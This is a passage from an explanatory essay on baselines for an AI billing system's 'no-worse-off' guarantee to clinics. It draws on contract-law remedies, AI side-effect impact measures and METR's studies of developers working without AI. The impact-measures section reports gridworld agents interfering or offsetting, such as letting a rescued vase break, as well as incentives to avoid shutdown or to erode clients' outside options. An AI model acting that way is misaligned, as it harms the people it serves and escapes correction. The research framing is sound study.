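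Indexing moves the baseline up and down with the earnings of similar clinics that don't use the system. This adjusts for inflation and keeps the floors affordable in some bad years. If a regional slump cuts independent clinics' earnings by a quarter, the floors fall from 40 to 30 each, and the system can pay them out of 70. If the system's own mistakes caused the bad year, the floors stay at 40, as they should. But an index requires clinics that stayed outside, and where most have joined, the system may have reduced what the rest can earn. Using clinics in a distant region avoids that problem, but their earnings don't reflect local events, such as a new hospital opening next door to Ash.

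Adjusting only for changes the system did not cause would account for the hospital, and it comes closest to the never-joined baseline. If the hospital takes business worth 8 from Ash, the baseline falls to 32. If Ash's clerks forget how to code claims because the system does it for them, the baseline doesn't change. But the cause of a change can be hard to establish. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of a busier winter. Retirements are also hard to classify. A clerk who retired might have left anyway, but without the system Ash would have trained a successor.

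Weak evidence also creates a legal problem. Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, find that a contract based on a noisy signal may need terms that courts would see as punitive and refuse to enforce. A likely reason is that an unreliable signal affects behaviour only if a lot of money depends on it.

An expiry date needs the least information, just a calendar and one assessment every few years. If Ash can relearn its old methods within a year, it can do without them for four years and practise in the fifth. But the provider and Birch also know the date, and they have more to gain from obstructing Ash as the date approaches. The sunset provisions that Dziuda and Loeper recommend worked in the flu example because when each agreement expired, the clinics went back to separate appointments, which both could still run. When Ash's guarantee expires, Ash can fall back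 only on what is left of its alternative, so it loses 15 a year from then on unless it has rebuilt that alternative in time.

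## How does the law protect people who gave up an alternative because of a promise?

Suppose the provider promised to keep its no-worse-off guarantee for as long as Ash remained a member, but cancels it after ten years. Ash, which can now earn only 10 alone, sues. How much the provider owes depends on what the court compares Ash's 10 with. Courts have long heard similar claims from people who sold a business or passed up other work because of a promise that someone later broke.

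### Three ways to measure the loss

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, distinguished three interests that a court can protect. The *restitution interest* is in getting back what the promisee gave the promisor. The *reliance interest* is in undoing the harm from relying on the promise. The *expectation interest* is in getting the value of what the promisor promised.

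Suppose a clinic pays a provider 10 in advance for an AI system and spends 15 training its clerks to use it. The system would have been worth 60 to the clinic, but the provider cancels before the system starts, and the training is useless elsewhere.

| Interest | What the court tries to do | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Make the provider return what it received | 10 |
| Reliance | Put the clinic where it would be without the promise | 25 |
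| Expectation | Put the clinic where it would be if the provider had kept the promise | 60 |

With the system, the clinic would have ended up 60 − 25 = 35 ahead. It is now 25 behind, so it needs 60 to make up the difference.

If the clinic had made a bad deal, its reliance damages would be lower. Under section 349 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) 349 Reliance Damages* shows, the court subtracts any loss that the clinic would have made anyway, if the provider can prove it with reasonable certainty. If the system had been worth only 18 to the clinic, the clinic would have lost 7 even with the system running, so it would get 18 instead of 25. (The Restatement is a summary of American common law. It does not bind judges, but they often cite it as if it did.)

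Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help and expectation the weakest. They argued, following Aristotle, that if one person loses a unit and another gains it, the gap between them grows by two units, but if the unit disappears, the gap grows by only one. By this reasoning, Ash has a stronger complaint when it loses 15 a year to Birch than when it loses 15 a year and nobody gains.

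### Where would Ash be without the promise?

Fuller and Perdue describe the aim of reliance damages as putting the promisee in as good a position as before the promise. Section 344 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Remedies* reproduces, refers instead to the position the promisee would have been in "had the contract not been made". These positions are nearly the same if the provider cancels within a month, but they can differ a lot after ten years.

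Ash earned 40 a year when it joined and could earn 10 now. Restoring Ash to its old position, the frozen baseline, takes 30 a year. The Restatement's version uses the position Ash would be in without the contract, which is the never-joined baseline. Ash would then receive 40 a year if it would now earn 50 had it stayed independent, but only 15 if it would now earn 25.

Fuller and Perdue's own reasoning also leads to the never-joined baseline, because they argue that the reliance interest can include opportunities the promisee passed up. Suppose the clinic in the table had turned down another provider whose system would have left it 22 ahead. It is now 25 behind, so its reliance loss is the difference, 47. If the other system would have left it 35 ahead, its reliance loss would be 60, the same as its expectation loss.

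Fuller and Perdue argue that the two measures would always be equal in a hypothetical society with perfect markets, because anyone who signed one contract would be passing up another just as good. Their example is doctors who charge the full fee for a missed appointment. The doctor seems to be claiming the promised fee, but the charge also makes up for another patient the doctor could have seen.

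Ash's reliance loss depends on what alternatives it had when it joined. If several similar systems would have given it 60 a year, the loss is close to its expectation loss. If its only alternative was to stay independent, the loss is smaller. But a rival system might have left Ash just as dependent, in which case Ash can't assume it would still be getting 60 there.

Fuller and Perdue also make a practical argument for awarding expectation damages. People rely on a contract through many small acts and omissions, which are hard to prove and harder to value. If courts required proof of this reliance, businesses would hesitate to rely on promises, and trade would suffer. Ash could never list every claim that its clerks didn't code by hand, but it may be able to prove that the provider promised it 60.

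### When a promise is not part of a contract

A provider might make its guarantee only in a sales presentation, not in the contract. Courts used to give little help to people who relied on such promises. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s, a man wrote to his brother's widow that he would give her a place to raise her family. She left the land where she was comfortably settled and moved more than sixty miles. He housed her well for two years, then moved her to an uncomfortable house in the woods, and finally made her leave. She won $200 at trial, but the appeal court reversed the judgment because it saw the promise as a mere gift.

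American courts can now enforce some of these promises through *promissory estoppel*. Section 90 of the Restatement sets several conditions for enforcement. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reproduces the section with its official comments.

Someone must have made a promise, and a general statement of intention may be too vague to count as one. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a couple in Maine had long spoken of leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000, and her father agreed to the site and did much of the building. When her parents refused to transfer the land, the trial court ruled that their statements were too indefinite to enforce, partly because nobody had agreed on the boundaries. Maine's highest court set that judgment aside, noting that the trial court had not considered the parents' actions along with their statements. A provider's conduct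 could matter in the same way, for example if its engineers helped Ash shut down its old software.

The promisor should also reasonably have expected the promise to lead to "action or forbearance", and the promise must actually have done so. Forbearance means not doing something, such as not looking for other work. In one Restatement illustration, an employer promises a pension of $200 a month to someone who has worked there for 40 years. The employee retires and doesn't work elsewhere for several years while the employer pays the pension. The employer can't then stop paying. This resembles Ash's situation, since someone who has been retired for years will probably find it harder to get another job.

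Finally, enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. Courts may consider how reasonable and substantial the reliance was and how formally the promisor made the promise. They may also award less than the promise was worth.

### The baker who wanted a supermarket

The best-known case of this kind is *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 1965. In a Restatement illustration that closely follows the case, a franchise company tells a bakery owner who wants to run a supermarket that it will set him up in a store for $18,000. On the company's advice, he moves to another town and buys a small grocery to gain experience. The company later advises him to sell the grocery, just before the summer tourist season, and then to sell his bakery to raise money. It tells him that "everything is ready to go," but then asks for considerably more than $18,000,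 and the talks collapse.

| What the baker lost | Can he recover it? |
|---|---|
| Money lost on selling the grocery | Yes |
| Money lost on selling the bakery | Yes |
| Moving and temporary living expenses | Yes |
| Profits the grocery would have made | No |
| The value of the supermarket franchise | No |

According to the Restatement, he can't recover the last two because the parties never completed their agreement, and many details were still open when the talks ended. Denying him the grocery's profits also fits a baseline in which he never dealt with the company. Without its promises, he would probably never have bought the grocery, but he would still have had his bakery. The award covers the loss of the bakery's profits only indirectly. It pays him the difference between the bakery's market value and what he sold it for, and because that value reflects what buyers expect the bakery to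 earn, the payment replaces some of its future profits.

Ash can't sell its clerks' ability to code claims, so it has no such price to prove its loss when that ability fades. Courts often use "reliance" to mean only money spent because of a promise. If a court did so here, Ash might recover what it spent on retraining but not the 30 a year by which the value of its alternative has fallen.

A promisor's bad faith can raise the award. In another illustration, a radio distributor mistakenly tells a man that the manufacturer will soon make him a dealer, and he spends $1,150 preparing. He can recover the $1,150, but not the profit he expected on his first 30 radios. Suppose instead that the distributor lied with the manufacturer's approval, and required the man to buy a dead dealer's stock to settle what the manufacturer felt it owed the dealer's widow. The manufacturer would then owe him the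 lost profit too. A provider that knowingly gave false assurances to get Ash to close its old billing office might therefore owe more than one that was merely too optimistic.

### Should the award follow the promise or the loss?

English judges disagreed about how to protect such people in *Guest v Guest*, a case of *proprietary estoppel*. This doctrine protects people who reasonably rely, to their detriment, on a promise of an interest in property. Andrew Guest lived and worked on his parents' farm for about 32 years at relatively low pay because they had promised that he would inherit a substantial share of it. They fell out, and in 2014 his parents removed him from their wills.

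The trial judge awarded Andrew £1.3 million, based on half the value of the dairy business and 40% of the value of the land and buildings. His parents argued that he should receive only what his work had added to the farm or what he could have earned elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court's summary, *Guest and another (Appellant) v Guest (Respondent)* (2022), describes how the five judges split.

Three of the judges, led by Lord Briggs, thought the wrong lay in going back on the promise, so the simplest remedy was to enforce it. They considered the size of Andrew's loss only to check that the award wasn't out of all proportion. For example, if someone promised a carer a mansion and died a few months later, the carer need not get the mansion. But the three judges also found that the £1.3 million was too much, because Andrew would receive it while his parents were still alive. They let his parents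 choose between putting the farm in trust for their children, while keeping the use of it for life, and paying Andrew a reduced sum at once.

Lord Leggatt and Lord Stephens would have awarded £610,000, an estimate of how much more Andrew would have earned by working elsewhere. They thought the law should choose the remedy that cost his parents least while ensuring that he was no worse off for having relied on the promise. Lord Briggs objected that market wages would not reflect everything a person loses by passing up other opportunities.

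Suppose the provider promised Ash 60 a year, an independent Ash would now earn 45, and Ash can actually earn 10. Ash would get 50 a year under Lord Briggs's approach (60 less 10) and 35 under Lord Leggatt's (45 less 10). Neither approach would limit Ash to the 10, as a recomputed baseline would. Lord Leggatt's estimate also shows that a judge can put a figure on an alternative that someone went without for three decades, though it's easier to look up farm wages than to work out what a clinic would have earned.

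Proprietary estoppel concerns property such as land, so Ash probably couldn't use it to claim a share of the clinics' earnings.

### Careers given up during a marriage

English divorce law can also compensate for a loss that built up over many years by agreement, even if no one broke a promise. In *Miller; McFarlane* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave three reasons for moving money from one spouse to the other. According to Wikivorce, these were needs that arose from the relationship, compensation for "relationship-generated disadvantage", and sharing what the marriage had produced.

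Julia McFarlane gave up her career as a solicitor in the City of London to support her husband, a corporate tax accountant, and their three children, according to The Independent. The House of Lords restored an order that he pay her £250,000 a year, which a lower court had limited to five years. According to Law Gazette's *The price of divorce*, Lady Hale observed that one spouse often has to compromise so that the other can get ahead. She called a wife like Mrs McFarlane "the best example" of someone who deserved compensation.

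This is closer to Ash's situation than a failed franchise deal is. Neither spouse has to have done anything wrong, and both may have gained from the arrangement while it lasted, but one still leaves the marriage with much poorer prospects than the other.

Lawyers disagree about what the compensation is for. *Maybe Compensation Isn’t What You Think* argues that it should reduce the economic gap after divorce that results from how the spouses divided their roles, rather than pay one of them for the value of a lost career. If Ash's alternative has fallen from 40 to 10 and Birch's is still 40, Ash's loss and the gap between the two clinics are both 30. If Birch's alternative has also fallen from 40 to 10, each clinic has lost 30 but there is no gap to reduce.

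Claims like Mrs McFarlane's rarely succeed. Kingsley Napley (2020), the firm that represented the wife in *RC v JC*, described her claim as the first reported success since 2006. Courts may seldom need compensation as a separate ground, because a wife who receives half of the couple's wealth may already have enough to make up for the career she gave up.

The husband pays in these cases, and his nearest equivalent among the clinics is Birch. That is useful because Birch receives the 15 a year that Ash loses under yearly bargaining. But the rule in these cases applies to spouses, so the clinics would probably have to write a similar one into their own agreement.

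### Can protection make people rely too much?

If courts compensate people for any loss from a broken promise, people have little reason to allow for the chance that a promise will fail. The economist Steven Shavell developed this criticism of full compensation in 1980. *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance* (Eisenberg and McDonnell, 2002) explains and disputes it.

Suppose Ash invests x in adapting to the system. The investment is worth 20√x if the provider keeps the system running and nothing if it shuts the system down, which has a 20% chance of happening. The expected net gain is

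0.8 × 20√x − x,

which is largest at x = 64. The table shows what Ash would invest under different remedies, assuming that the chance of a shutdown stays the same.

| What Ash receives after a shutdown | Ash invests | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 64 |
| A fixed sum | 64 | 64 |
| The x it spent (reliance damages) | 100 | 60 |
| The full 20√x (expectation damages) | 100 | 60 |

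With expectation damages, Ash gets 20√x whatever happens, so it invests as if the provider were certain to continue. Reliance damages also lead Ash to invest too much, because it gets its money back if the system shuts down. If the provider owes nothing, Ash has the right incentive, but the provider can shut down too readily. Shavell preferred expectation damages to reliance damages because expectation damages at least make the provider consider everything Ash would lose.

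A fixed sum avoids over-reliance because Ash can't increase it by investing more. A promise to top up Ash's earnings to 40 doesn't avoid it, since the payment grows as Ash's alternative gets worse.

Rogerson (1984), in *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, allowed the parties to bargain after a breach. Without enforceable contracts, they invest too little because of hold-up. With any of the three common remedies, they invest too much. A court order to carry out the contract does best, followed by expectation damages and then reliance damages. (Edlin and Reichelstein's contracts avoid this problem by also adjusting how much work the contract promises.)

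Eisenberg and McDonnell accept the logic but think over-reliance is rare in practice. Much of what people spend on a contract is unavoidable once they have signed it. A concert promoter has to rent a hall no matter how likely the band is to cancel, and has a real choice only about extras such as advertising. Over-reliance also wastes little when breach is unlikely. If the chance of a shutdown in the example were 2%, Ash would invest 100 instead of 96, and the waste would be only 0.04.

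This reply is weaker for a system that clinics use for a decade. A 5% chance of a shutdown each year adds up to about 40% over ten years. If Ash's investment paid off only at the end, the best amount would be 36, and investing 100 would waste 16. Ash also has a choice about much of what makes it dependent. It has to move its records to join, but it can keep its old software licence.

Legal limits on damages also discourage reckless reliance. Under section 90, a court can consider whether Ash's reliance was reasonable. In ordinary contract cases, Ash can't recover losses that were unforeseeable, that it can't prove with reasonable certainty, or that it could have avoided after the breach. The last limit is called *mitigation*. If Ash could relearn its old methods within a year, it might recover one year's shortfall of 30, but not 300 for a decade. But mitigation applies only after the provider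 breaks its promise, so it doesn't require Ash to keep a clerk in practice before then.

### Why a provider's guarantee is a harder case

No reported case or academic work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply these doctrines to dependence on an AI service. Ash would therefore have to argue by analogy, and the analogy is weak in several places.

The promise may be too vague to protect Ash. If a court read "no worse off" as a comparison with Ash's current outside option, the provider would not have broken its promise. Ash would do better to argue that both sides meant "no worse off than if Ash had never joined". The provider's sales material, or its help in closing down Ash's old systems, might support that reading.

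A provider can also protect itself through its written terms. They might state that nothing outside the contract counts as a promise, which would make it harder for Ash to show that it reasonably relied on a salesperson's assurance. They might also limit the provider's liability to a year's fees. If Ash pays 10 a year in fees and has lost 30 a year, it would recover only 10, or four months of losses, even if it won its whole claim.

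Gradual losses are another difficulty. The baker could point to the day he sold his bakery and to the advice that led him to do it. Ash's clerks lost their skills over thousands of claims that they didn't code by hand, none of which was worth a lawsuit on its own. Fuller and Perdue argued for awarding the value of the promise, so that nobody has to add up small losses. But they doubted that this reasoning applied to promises under section 90, where the promisee has to prove substantial reliance anyway.

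Ash may also have nobody to sue for the money that went to Birch. Birch never promised Ash anything, and the provider may have gained nothing from the change in the split.

A written guarantee of a specific amount, such as 40 a year for as long as Ash is a member, would remove much of this difficulty. Ash could then sue for breach of contract and claim the difference between 40 and what it received, without having to prove when its clerks forgot how to do the work.

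## What do AI impact measures show about the choice of a baseline?

A court that awards reliance damages has to work out where Ash would be if the provider had never made its promise. AI researchers faced a similar question when they tried to build agents that do a job without damaging anything else. To penalise an agent for damage, they had to choose what to compare the world with. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021.

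The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. If its designers reward it only for reaching the other side quickly, it has no reason to spare the vase. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else a robot might break. An *impact measure* is a general penalty on an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

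r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline state*. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much that deviation matters. Suppose β is 1, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 2, and walking round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 1 because it takes longer. The robot will walk round the vase. A robot that gets a reward of 50 for making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it can't get that reward any other way.

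### Three baseline states

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each resembles one of the baselines for Ash.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Nearest equivalent for Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Frozen |
| Inaction since the start | The world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything | Never-joined |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at this step only | Recomputed |

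The last match is the least exact. Stepwise inaction and a recomputed baseline both take the effects of all earlier steps as given. But the stepwise penalty still penalizes an agent for each new change it makes, while a system with a recomputed guarantee faces no penalty for lowering Ash's alternative.

The match for the inaction baseline depends on what "inaction" means. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent's presence alone can change things, so a world where it does nothing may differ from one where nobody deployed it. For example, a clinic might let its bookkeeper go after buying the system, even if it never switched the system on.

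Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced stepwise inaction in *Conservative Agency*, where they point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about the world. The starting state makes sense as a baseline if people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. Inaction since the start assumes that things would go well if the agent left them alone. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to the agent. This last assumption is reasonable for Ash only while Ash can still adapt.

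### How far has the world changed?

The designers also need a way to measure the deviation. If they check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases brings the same penalty as breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many options the agent has closed off:

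d = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so it raises the penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures impact using goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them. In the experiments, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The method penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

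### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in *gridworlds*, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to reach another square and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. In another, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off.

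The table shows what agents did when the researchers used relative reachability with discounting, meaning that states further away count as harder to reach.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

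Nobody has eaten the sushi at the start, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state has a reason to stop the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They call the behaviour with the vase *offsetting*. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward of 50 and then lets the vase break to avoid further penalties. An agent with no penalty almost always saved the vase, so the penalty caused this failure.

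Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five tests of their own, all of which their full method passed. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. It put a rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. The researchers designed these small worlds to expose particular faults, so the results show what behavior a baseline can encourage but not how often that behavior would occur in practice.

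Similar faults could arise at the clinics. A system penalised for any change since Ash joined would have a reason to discourage Ash's clerks from retiring. Suppose instead that the system earned a one-off bonus for teaching the clerks to manage better without it, and was then penalised for every difference from a world in which Ash never joined. It would have a reason to let them forget what they had learned. A no-worse-off guarantee avoids this second problem because it counts only shortfalls.

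### Why undoing is sometimes good

Stepwise inaction passed these tests, but it handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By then it will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes the breakage.

Researchers dealt with this by adding *inaction rollouts*. They simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, from both the current state and the baseline state, and compare the results. The falling vase breaks only in the simulation that starts from the current state, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

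*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that rollouts don't fully solve the problem. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the door stays closed and the vase intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

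Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Designers therefore face a trade-off. Inaction since the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction removes both reasons.

Krakovna and her co-authors recommended using inaction since the start as the baseline, and suggested using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent received a reward for every step on which the vase was intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, it would lose reward by letting the vase break.

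Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to using a reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to work might also make the agent ignore harm that follows from finishing its task. Many tasks, such as billing, have no clear end at which to start giving the reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

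Krakovna accepted part of this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how a reward could include every good consequence of a success such as a cancer cure, which lets people live longer and do more. She said designers might reset the baseline once the agent had completed its task, but that this felt "a bit hacky" and she had no good answer.

### From gridworlds to working agents

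Later research has mostly applied impact penalties in larger settings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used attainable utility preservation in large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die out. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

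By 2026, researchers were applying similar penalties to agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares each action with a cautious alternative available at that moment, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else, and adjusts the weight of the penalty as harm occurs. The comparison therefore starts from the current state, as it does with stepwise inaction.

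*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do one another favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising such harm cut the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of all favours that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the penalty worked partly by making them less helpful. The paper also tested automatic reports of errors caused by the agents' earlier actions, which seemed to help them keep doing favours in safer ways. Such reports can deal with delayed effects, but only if someone is still checking when the damage appears. At Ash, someone would have to test whether the clerks can still code claims.

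This work has made impact penalties more practical, but the trade-off over offsetting seems to be roughly where Lindner and colleagues left it.

### Losing one kind of claim a month

A slow loss at Ash shows why delayed effects matter for the guarantee. Suppose that at the end of each month, the system takes over one more kind of insurance claim from Ash's clerks. The clerks can still code that kind by hand for six months without practice, but then they forget how. Each kind they forget lowers what Ash could earn alone by 1 a year. Here, "doing nothing" means the system leaves the division of work as it is.

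After three years, the system has taken over 36 kinds of claim. The clerks have forgotten how to handle 30 of them, so Ash's alternative has fallen from 40 kinds to 10. Unless the clerks start practising again, they will forget the other six within six months, and Ash's alternative will fall to 4.

The last column of the table adds a new hospital, which reduces what Ash could earn alone by 5 a year, whether or not Ash ever joined the system.

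| Baseline | Loss measured after three years | Loss measured if the hospital has opened |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| Inaction since the start | 40 − 10 = 30 | 35 − 5 = 30 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with long rollouts | 1 for the latest month, 36 in total | 1 for the latest month, 36 in total |

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the right answer only if nothing else has changed. Once the hospital opens, this baseline counts 5 against the system that the system didn't cause. Using inaction since the start as the baseline separates the system's effect from the hospital's.

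Without rollouts, stepwise inaction measures no loss. If the system had taken over nothing in the latest month, Ash could still earn only 10 today, because that month's change takes six months to have an effect. The same was true in every earlier month, so the monthly comparisons add up to zero even though Ash has lost three quarters of its alternative. A recomputed guarantee also fails to measure this loss.

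Rollouts correct this if they extend far enough ahead. Without discounting, each month's change registers as an eventual loss of 1 for Ash. These losses total 36 over three years, including the 6 still to come. A five-month rollout would show no loss. Krakovna and colleagues made a similar criticism of the rollouts Turner's team used, which compared the two simulations at a single later step and so missed anything that happened after it.

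Long rollouts still leave the open door problem. The system could hand back the six kinds of claim that the clerks still remember how to handle, which would keep Ash's alternative at 10 instead of letting it fall to 4. If the penalty looked ahead and used inaction since the start as its baseline, handing them back would reduce the measured loss from 36 to 30. Under stepwise inaction, the system has already been penalized for those six changes, and reversing them would not reduce that penalty. If the penalty also counted gains as deviations, as attainable utility preservation does, the system would be penalized again for handing them back.

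### What counts as doing nothing?

The example depends on defining inaction as leaving the division of work unchanged. If inaction instead meant that the system stopped working, nobody would send out bills for 36 kinds of claim, and almost any service, however bad, would look harmless by comparison.

Krakovna and colleagues gave a similar example in 2018, in which a car crashes if its driver does nothing on a winding road. An impact measure that used the crash as its baseline would not penalize an agent for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but said it was hard to define one that would suit every task. Lindner and colleagues add that a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start can be just as unsafe if the agent takes over a moving car.

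A contract could settle the definition for one system. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the side effects of AI agents as an insurance problem, compares each action with doing nothing or with a default named in the contract. The contract also lists what the agent must not be free to change unnoticed, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. A clerk's ability to code claims isn't among the paper's examples, so Ash would have to add it to the list.

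Chance makes the baseline of inaction since the start harder to define. Krakovna and her co-authors imagine a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. If he walks in, the agent shouldn't interfere, and if he doesn't, the agent shouldn't break the vase. Averaging the two cases gives the wrong baseline for both. Similarly, if the hospital had a 50% chance of opening, Ash's never-joined baseline would average 37.5, but it should be 35 if the hospital opened and 40 if it didn't. In a simulation, researchers can rerun events with the same random numbers and change only the agent's actions. Krakovna and her co-authors say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

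### Where the comparison fails

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the AI system can do, but the guarantee concerns what Ash can do without it. A system that can code every claim itself loses few options when Ash's clerks forget how, so it might receive only a small penalty. The calculation above avoided this problem by measuring Ash's earnings alone.

An impact measure also doesn't determine what anyone is owed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure how much an agent has changed its environment, not to judge how well it has performed. A system that changed nothing would receive no penalty, but it might still owe Ash money under a frozen guarantee if the hospital had reduced Ash's earnings. Knowing that the system caused a loss of 30 doesn't settle whether the provider, Birch or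 Ash should bear it.

That may depend on whether Ash agreed to the change. The vase has no owner to consent to its being broken, but Ash can decide to stop training clerks in a tedious skill. A general penalty treats this chosen loss the same as one Ash never noticed. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people want.

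The people in the gridworlds don't bargain, either. The person waiting for the sushi can't threaten to leave the restaurant, and nobody gets a larger share when the vase breaks. But when Ash and Birch bargain each year, Birch gains if Ash's alternative gets worse.

The agent's incentives also differ from those of a shared AI system. The agent can't change the starting state or what would have happened if it had never acted. Under stepwise inaction, its past damage does become part of later baselines, but the formula doesn't reward it for lowering them. A gridworld agent with a stepwise baseline merely has no reason to close the door, whereas a shared system with a recomputed baseline may have a reason to erode outside options, since that lowers the baseline.

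## Can life without the system still be measured after years of use?

A researcher can rerun a gridworld simulation without the agent to see how it would look, but nobody can rerun Ash's last ten years. Ash earned 40 a year on its own when it joined. Someone checking the guarantee today may instead want to know what Ash would earn if it left now, or if it had never joined. Suppose the true answers are 10 and 45.

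Switching the system off at Ash can reveal only the recomputed baseline, which is 10. Estimating the never-joined baseline, which is 45, requires a comparable clinic that never joined.

### When METR took AI away

The evaluation group METR (2026) made the best-documented attempt to take AI away from people who are used to it. In an earlier study, using data from February to June 2025, METR had found that AI slowed experienced open-source programmers. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Their median experience was ten years.

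The developers worked on their own projects and described each task before a lottery determined whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took, giving METR data on more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
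| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates suggest, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

A growing share of developers told METR they would not do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The study therefore missed the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably discouraged more of them from joining.

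Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has six tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and four that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 140 hours to 62, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

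Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the lottery ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an AI agent handled it.

If Ash's clerks volunteer only the easy claims for a test without the system, the same bias will make Ash's outside option look better than it is.

### Unwilling or unable?

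METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers now expecting AI to save them more time. One developer compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Preferring to work with AI does not necessarily mean that a developer can no longer program by hand.

Even if nobody had refused, the study would not have shown whether the developers had lost any skill, because it compares work with and without AI at one point in time. Suppose a task took 100 minutes by hand in early 2025 and 119 minutes with AI. A later result of −18% could mean that the task now takes 82 minutes with AI and still takes 100 by hand, or that it still takes 119 minutes with AI but now takes 145 by hand. The first explanation is far more plausible, since AI tools improved a great deal during 2025, but the percentage alone cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters for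 Ash because only slower work by hand would lower what it could earn alone.

To separate the two, researchers need to know how long comparable tasks took without AI at both dates. The ten returning developers worked without AI in both studies, but they chose their own tasks each time and may have chosen them differently in the second study.

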